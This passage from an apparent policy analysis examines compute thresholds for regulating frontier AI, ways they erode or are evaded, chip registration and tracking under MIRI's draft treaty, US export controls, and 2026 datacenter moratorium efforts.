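Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other measures alongside compute. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but much of the evidence since 2024 has supported her.

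GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reportedly took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was less capable at most tasks. OpenAI has not published a figure for either. If the reports are right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Heim and Koessler claim that less compute means a weaker model, but this is true only when the training method stays the same, and OpenAI had begun to rely more on reinforcement learning.

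Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each problem, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as one above it this way. But he adds that a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute, because its performance would plateau long before that, and raising the plateau takes research.

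Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't help regulators much. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, since there is no backward step, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Working 10,000 times as long would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, still less than a millionth of its training compute. A regulator who looked only at the total couldn't distinguish the quick answer from the long one.

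Aguirre's separate limit on speed is meant to address this problem. It applies to whole systems of connected models, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the work among many copies. But the limit is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is what about 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could write more than a billion tokens a second within it. The limit might stop a superintelligence that needs an enormous datacenter to think quickly, but it would do little about a smaller system that was dangerous at ordinary speeds. Ord notes that when a threshold includes inference, whether a model exceeds it depends on how people use the model, so the developer may not know in advance.

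Distillation is a third way around a threshold. A large "teacher" model writes text or solves problems, and the developer trains a smaller "student" on the results. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could come close to its teacher while staying under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and nine trillion others takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. Even if the law counts the compute the teacher used to write the tokens, as the EU's recital suggests, the total is under 4 × 10²⁴. That total excludes the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

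Fenwick notes that EU law also lets officials classify models by indicators and benchmarks. Under MIRI's agreement, the student model's training run would be illegal if its total exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and below that inspectors would have to approve the method. Distillation is therefore mainly a problem for rules with a single threshold and no requirements below it.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* raises a different objection, that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. They are probably right about oversight rules, since few companies would redesign their training to avoid writing a report. A ban creates a much stronger incentive, because if the only legal way to build a better model is to get more from 10²⁴ FLOP, the best researchers will work on that.

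### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Even without that incentive, the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 / log g.

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, citing Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of past progress in language models. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2.5 for image recognition. The table adds two faster rates, 6 and 16, to show how much the results depend on g. Its last column gives the size of the training run that would be needed with today's methods to match a 10²⁴ run three years from now.

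| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5 years | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, then in three years the largest run MIRI's ceiling allows would achieve what now takes a run well above the EU's threshold. At 16× a year, it would match a present-day run larger than Aguirre's cap allows.

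All of these rates are uncertain. The 3× estimate measures the fall in compute needed to reproduce a level of performance that someone had already reached, and it mostly covers the first large training run. It may therefore miss gains from reinforcement learning and inference, in which case real progress is faster. Progress could be slower under a treaty, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and a treaty would stop many of them. Some inventions also help large runs much more than small ones, so progress among the largest models may be a poor guide to what someone could do with a small cluster. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, and an average rate doesn't show this.

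Cheaper chips add to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4× a year. Combined with the 3× annual gain from algorithms, this divides the price of a given capability by about 4.2 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $1 million in three years. The threshold would have to cover many more developers, most of whom nobody monitors now.

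### Lowering the threshold

Miotti writes that dangerous AI will need fewer computing resources over time, so his draft would have countries meet at least once a year to review the ban threshold. MIRI's agreement would allow faster changes. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change in place after that would require approval from the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

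If the council lowered the ceiling by a factor of three every year, it would reach 10²² after about four years. That is the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins today, and 16 H100s can reach it in a week. After another four years the ceiling would be 10²⁰, which a single H100 can reach in 28 hours. Inspectors would then have to look for training runs in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

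Oversight thresholds, by contrast, come under pressure to rise. The compute used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold that once covered only a few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. On recent trends, between 103 and 306 models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 could exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with a fixed staff would want to raise the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think it should do so if the models above the threshold prove to pose little risk. Alternatively, the regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest run so far. About 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, which is a manageable number. A relative threshold would suit an agency that wants to examine the leading models, but it would not work for a ban, because the limit would rise whenever someone trained a larger model.

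California left open how its definition of a frontier model should change. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Heim and Koessler claim both as advantages of compute, so the department may find it hard to recommend a different measure.

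### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI's researchers conclude that a compute ceiling can't last unless algorithms stop improving. Article VIII of their proposed agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them. It would also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods for training across scattered sites, which would make illegal runs harder to find. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind.

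To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose projects come close to the line. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Both governments and scientists have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to perform certain recombinant DNA experiments.

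These precedents are less encouraging than they first appear. Nuclear weapons research needs rare materials and has few civilian uses, whereas someone can test a new training method on rented chips and apply it to almost anything. US courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues also mention that US export rules once treated cryptography as a weapon, which held back its private use until 1996. Cryptography now protects online payments, so that case is at least as good an argument against restricting research as for it.

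How much the treaty hinders science depends on where the line falls. Article VIII permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. But the same methods often serve both. Suppose a biologist finds a way to train protein models with a tenth of the compute. If the method works equally well on language models, publishing it could make the treaty's compute ceiling ten times too high. The agreement provides for such accidents by calling on each country to set up a secure way to report and contain them. A result the biologist needs for her own work might therefore become secret because of what someone else could do with it.

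Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. That seems optimistic for chips, because the factories that make advanced AI chips also make processors for phones and scientific computers. A ban on improving "AI-relevant" manufacturing would slow improvements to those processors too.

A government could cap compute and leave research alone. By the same formula, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match today's 10²⁶ after about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by 3× a year, 2.6 years at 6×, and 1.7 years at 16×. That delay partly meets the challenge to anyone who accepts compute limits but rejects research limits, because a few years might be enough to build an inspection system or negotiate something better. It is not enough for MIRI's researchers, who want a halt that could last decades.

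### Regulating developers instead of models

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to regulate large AI developers rather than individual models. This avoids several of the problems above. A regulator that supervises a whole company doesn't need to decide whether a model distilled from another counts as new, or how to divide compute between training and inference. It can also examine how the company uses models it never releases.

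California and New York have moved partway toward this approach. New York's original act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. In both states, duties still apply only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations, so a rich company whose models all stay below that figure is not covered, however capable those models are.

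The change from spending to revenue matters for superintelligence because a start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend $300 million of it on training, and sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. New York would have treated that start-up as a large developer under the original act but won't under the amended one. However, the spending test in the New York State Senate's earlier text valued compute at average cloud prices when training began, so as chips became cheaper, developers could have done more and more training before reaching $100 million.

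California's legislature acknowledged the other weakness when it wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The small, capable model in the earlier example would fit that description if a start-up built it. If a large company built it, supervising the company might reveal the danger even though the model fell below a compute threshold.

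Developer-based rules are therefore a plausible replacement for compute thresholds in oversight, where the aim is to learn what the leading companies are doing, but they are a poor basis for a ban. A ban on large companies building superintelligence would still let small ones build it. Extending the ban to everyone would require regulators to find developers they have never heard of. Tracking chips could help, because those developers would still need them.

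## Registering and monitoring chips

A developer who reports a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's ceiling, may have miscounted or lied. An inspector can't determine the true total from the finished model, but can compare the report with the developer's hardware. A company with only 100 H100s cannot have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in the past month, even at full speed. This check fails if the company has more chips hidden in a warehouse or rents them abroad. Enforcing a training limit this way therefore requires a register of chips that covers nearly everyone who owns enough of them to matter.

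### What makes chips easier to check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, argues for checking compute because it is necessary for frontier AI, detectable, excludable (a government can keep people from getting it), quantifiable, and concentrated in a few companies. All five descriptions fit the largest datacenters, but they fit small clusters and rented chips less well.

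The board cites the roughly fourfold yearly growth in compute used for frontier models as evidence that compute is necessary. But this growth shows how much compute the leading developers want, and a dangerous system might need far less. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in two and a half years a single H100 could do work that takes 16 H100s today.

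Inspectors can detect large clusters of chips more easily than small ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Governments can withhold chips from developers, but developers can still rent access to chips that others own. The UN board warns that they could get around chip tracking by renting datacenter capacity in another country.

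Chips are also easy to measure, in operations per second or gigabytes of memory, but a precise limit encourages manufacturers to design products that fall just under it. NVIDIA designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay. The H20 was still useful for running trained models, and the US government banned its export that April.

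Concentration may be the most useful of these properties to regulators, because by monitoring a handful of factories they can count most new AI chips before they are sold.

### The 16-chip line

MIRI's agreement would require monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", defined as more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one room would exceed this limit. Chips count as together if they share a site, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is the combined memory of 16 H100s.

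The main calculation behind the number 16 is how long a banned training run would take. An H100's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and it doubles with 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half the maximum speed, which brings the 8-bit figure back to 989 trillion. Sixteen chips together therefore perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

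At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days. They need 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the ceiling on new training.

Few people would run chips continuously for two years to train an illegal model that was unremarkable by 2025 standards. The registration threshold protects much less against further training of existing models. The agreement would cap such training at 10²³ FLOP, because people can already download many powerful models. Sixteen unregistered chips could reach that cap in under three months. Scher and colleagues think training at this scale probably poses minimal risk, provided the agreement also stops research into better methods.

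Someone could also split a larger cluster across several sites. Ten offices with 15 H100s each would all fall below the threshold, but together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 78 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice there would be some delay, perhaps a lot. The agreement would forbid this arrangement because the chips work on the same job, but an inspector would first have to notice the offices, which would look ordinary.

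A lower threshold would close some of these gaps, and Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight H100s. They chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. That may change as computation gets cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $125,000 by the end of 2029, which many small businesses could afford.

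### Finding the chips that already exist

Under Article V of the agreement, each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, gather them into declared facilities and send the treaty's technical body a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they connect, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since someone might repair it.

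Large datacenters could usually stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues want the chips in few places because inspectors can't reliably verify from a distance what the chips now in use are doing. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features able to resist covert tampering by a capable government. The UN board found that experts' estimates for building verification into chips varied even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

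The table gives Scher and colleagues' training times, at the same speed per chip as before, and their judgment of how easily authorities could find a cluster of each size. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find | Deadline in the phased plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
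| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |

The clusters in the middle of the table are the most worrying, because a thousand H100s could complete a banned training run in less than two weeks and it is unclear whether anyone could find them from outside. Satellites and electricity records help mainly with sites of 10,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter, since a smelter uses enough power to hide the electricity use of a large datacenter. For smaller sites, authorities would rely on manufacturers' sales records, interviews with the technicians who install servers and cooling systems, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of chips.

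The deadlines in the last column come from an appendix to the agreement and conflict with Article V, which would give even the smallest covered clusters only 120 days. The appendix seems more realistic. Starting with the largest sites would also bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because relatively few datacenters hold the vast majority of them. But anyone with a few dozen chips would have well over a year to hide them.

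All of this assumes that each government is trying to find the chips inside its borders. A government that wanted a secret project could leave its own chips off the register, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of doing so. Foreign inspectors would then depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and spot checks of sales records. Sales records could help because even a classified project probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier at some point.

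### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with a version of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three of its plants can run. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

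Under the agreement, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory through packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared facility. They could tell AI chips from the phone processors that the same plants make, because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and much more high-bandwidth memory. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

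Sales of chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country long after it leaves the agreement. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile and then withdraws. Taiwan would probably not be a formal member, so Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

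These market shares are for 2025, and China is the main reason to doubt that they will last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, and their examples of a covered cluster include the CloudMatrix 384, which China's Huawei builds from 384 of its own chips. But Chinese companies were still renting American chips in Southeast Asia in late 2026, which suggests that Chinese factories could not yet make enough chips, or good enough ones, to meet demand.

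Growth in Chinese chip production would weaken American export controls more than it would weaken MIRI's agreement. The United States cannot restrict chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, but under the agreement inspectors could enter Huawei's factories, because China would be a founding member. However, there would be more factories to inspect, and China would lose less by withdrawing if it no longer needed TSMC or ASML.

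### American export controls

The United States already restricts chip exports, but it does so to slow AI development in China and some other countries. American companies may buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later.

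Policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added one on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce some of the new requirements. According to Mondaq, exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was.

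The administration then loosened the rules for China itself in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips. One condition is that a chip's sales to China cannot exceed half its U.S. sales.

These rules applied to shipments, so they did little to stop a company from using chips remotely. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, sells computing power to Chinese companies from datacenters in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion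 in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA.

A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a datacenter anywhere in the world that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

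This threshold of 758 H100s is 47 times MIRI's 16-chip line. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough chips to exceed MIRI's ceiling twice a month without the datacenter's supplier needing a licence. The bureau was not trying to enforce such a ceiling, although its rule calls AI chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors".

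The rule's identity checks, which require datacenters and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers, are closer to what a treaty would need. Malaysia's trade minister has said datacenters there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and a proposal in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. None of these measures is meant to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but inspectors could use the records as a starting point.

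### Whether the export controls have worked

The Cairo Review's essay argues that the controls have failed. It cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China, and DeepSeek's release of advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, but his point is reasonable, since a company that builds a good model with limited chips could still do better with more.

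Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, despite the controls. Even so, the controls seem to have some effect, because Chinese companies would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could easily buy the same ones at home. It is much harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without them.

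The harms are easier to identify, but no easier to total. The Cairo Review puts the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't show how it reached that figure. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. Its Commerce Ministry threatened further countermeasures after the November rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The same week, President Trump suggested the United States might allow sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

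The controls treat China as the opponent, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence. The Cairo Review argues that the controls block progress toward international safety rules, which can't work without China. Scher and colleagues cite them as an especially relevant precedent for restricting chip sales under a treaty. The controls show that a government can restrict chips on a large scale, but they may also have made it harder to persuade China that further restrictions would benefit everyone.

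### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government that knows where every sizable cluster is, and can send inspectors there, has considerable power over anyone who depends on AI. MIRI's draft also allows devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. The United States and China would both have to agree before the Council used them, but other countries might still worry about losing their computing in a dispute unrelated to superintelligence.

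Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but argue that the risk of authoritarianism is greater without an agreement, because a private company will then probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and conducts extensive surveillance. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

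The comparison will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. It also fits awkwardly with MIRI's main argument that nobody could control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks the US government already conducts too much surveillance won't find its existing programs reassuring. The safeguards, particularly the narrow powers, are a better answer. A list of machines and their locations reveals little about private life, but checking what the machines do could reveal much more. Inspectors might rerun some of a datacenter's work to confirm what its operator declared, and work done for a hospital could include patients' records.

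Governments have their own reasons to object. The UN board warns that even basic facts, such as the location and number of a country's chips, could expose strategic secrets. It suggests, among other things, a neutral datacenter that rival countries build and guard together. That might work for a few sensitive projects, but it would not help register the thousands of clusters that companies already own.

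### The cost to owners

Suppose a university laboratory has three servers with eight H100s each, together worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices. Under MIRI's agreement, the laboratory would still own the servers but would probably have to send them to a monitored facility and connect to them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. They are probably right about most laboratories, but it would be harder for one that bought its own servers because the law or a contract forbids confidential data from leaving the building.

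Governments could also buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity in the new facility. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The greater expense might come from idle chips, because an owner would have to switch off a cluster if inspectors could not confirm that it was doing only permitted work.

### The chips already sold

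Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their smuggling estimate, whose lower figure is 100,000 chips, supports this. If someone gathered 1 percent of those chips in one place, the resulting 1,000 H100s could pass MIRI's ceiling in 12 days.

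Hidden chips become somewhat less of a problem over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years. If production tracking worked from the first day of an agreement, the hidden chips would gradually wear out and nobody could replace them. Searches therefore matter most in the early years, when inspectors have the least experience.

Other critics think the agreement is too lenient because it lets the chips exist. A country could obey every rule, then expel the inspectors and start training on its registered chips. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling in under three hours, although building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They decided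 against this because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

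## Freezing datacenter construction and the argument against acting alone

A government that doesn't want to dismantle its AI chips could still stop adding to them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt datacenter construction across the United States, and in July New York froze the state's largest projects. ControlAI opposes an American freeze because it doubts that a freeze would prevent superintelligence and thinks no country should give up a precursor on its own.

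### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* counts a site as an AI datacenter if its owner develops or operates AI models there "at scale". Regardless of its use, a site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Adjoining sites under common ownership count as one, so a company couldn't stay under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

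The bill doesn't define "at scale". A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on three servers probably isn't covered, but a university with 2,000 chips couldn't be sure. The equipment test is much easier to apply, because an official can check it from building plans and electricity contracts, but it would miss some large sites. Twenty megawatts can power about 28,600 H100s, or perhaps half that once the rest of the servers and the cooling are included. At the speeds MIRI's researchers assume, even the smaller number would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in their agreement, in under a day. Only the vaguer "at scale" definition would cover a site that stayed just below 20 megawatts.

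The equipment test would also cover machines that have little to do with AI. Some cryptocurrency miners submerge their hardware in liquid and draw well over 20 megawatts. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 megawatts and mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The bill does not exempt research or government sites, so on a plain reading the laboratory could keep El Capitan running but could not upgrade it or build a successor.

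From the day it became law, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI datacenters, including work already under way. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could replace the chips in an existing datacenter with ones several times as fast. But the bill doesn't define upgrading, so a company that swapped a failed chip for a newer model could plausibly call it a repair.

A moratorium on datacenter construction would let existing datacenters keep operating. Companies could train models of any size, sell access to them and look for better algorithms. A company could even build a superintelligence in an existing datacenter without violating the moratorium.

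The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and the government would need policies to prevent job losses. New datacenters could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs and get the consent of the communities they affected.

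Few of these conditions concern superintelligence. The approval process would have to consider "the future of humanity", but only before a product's release, so a company could train a superintelligence and use it internally without approval. The freeze could also outlast a successful ban on superintelligence if Congress had not settled who should pay for power lines. However, Congress could pass a later law repealing the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

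The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI datacenter, and could use subpoenas and inspections to verify them. The reports would cover topics including energy, water, noise and wages, but not how many chips a site has or what they are computing. Someone looking for a dangerous training run could only estimate the number of chips from energy use.

The last part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI datacenters, or for other large-scale AI use, to countries without laws comparable to those that would end the freeze. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build a catastrophic AI. Probably no country has such laws. The United States wouldn't have them either when the ban took effect,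 so it would be demanding that countries such as Britain and Japan adopt rules that Congress had not passed. Which countries the ban covered would depend heavily on the meaning of "comparable", because a country might require safety approval for AI products but see no reason to guarantee union jobs in datacenters.

### Which freezes are in force

Congress has not passed the moratorium. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and it had 20 Democratic co-sponsors by November. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

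Their prospects improved in the midterm elections of 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for More Perfect Union, an advocacy group that welcomed the result, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium. Two weeks after the election, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, co-author of the Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, had already urged his fellow Republicans to pass one before they lost their majority, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported. But President Trump wants faster construction and could veto a moratorium, and Democrats alone lack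 the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

State governments have moved faster. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order on 14 July. The state will issue no discretionary permits for datacenters that use 50 megawatts or more unless it had already deemed the application complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would halt permits above 20 megawatts for one year and includes efficiency goals and benefits for host communities, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. The bill was still on its way to Hochul on 2 December, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

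| Measure | Sites covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI use at scale, or above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Before Congress |
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | In force for one year from July |
| New York legislature's bill | Above 20 MW | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Maine bill | 20 MW or more | Governor vetoed it in April |
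| Texas grid pause | New datacenter connections to the grid | Temporary, during an energy audit |

Texas may soon matter more than New York because, by an estimate Heffernan cites, it accounts for nearly 30 percent of the American datacenter capacity due to open in 2028. Slade and colleagues report that Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections during an audit, and that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, promised an immediate moratorium on approvals and construction.

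Most of the other freezes are local. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) found that in July fourteen state legislatures had bills to restrict datacenters, but towns and counties had enacted most of the restrictions in force. On 3 November voters favored new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other counts differ slightly. Many of these measures set a cap, often at 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Developers have challenged local moratoria in court, and Mondaq reports that several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced theirs in response.

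### Why people support a freeze

Most supporters have reasons other than superintelligence. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said utility bills and datacenters came up in almost every conversation, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Residents also object to noise, water use and air pollution, and Capital B reports that developers are more likely to build in communities of color. Exit polls found that 76 percent of voters opposed new datacenters in their communities, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.

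Some supporters in Congress want to slow AI itself. Sanders says a pause would give democracy time to catch up with the technology, while Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance, sexual deepfakes and an "existential harm" from AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in the same program, according to Heffernan.

People who fear superintelligence have gained many allies, but they could lose them quickly. A datacenter that built its own power plant, recycled its water and paid its neighbors generously would answer most local complaints and could still train a dangerous model. Congress is already considering narrower remedies. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to have state regulators consider making datacenters above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, though Senate Democrats blocked the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's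 *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If such a law worked, many voters would lose their main reason to support a freeze.

### Would a freeze prevent superintelligence?

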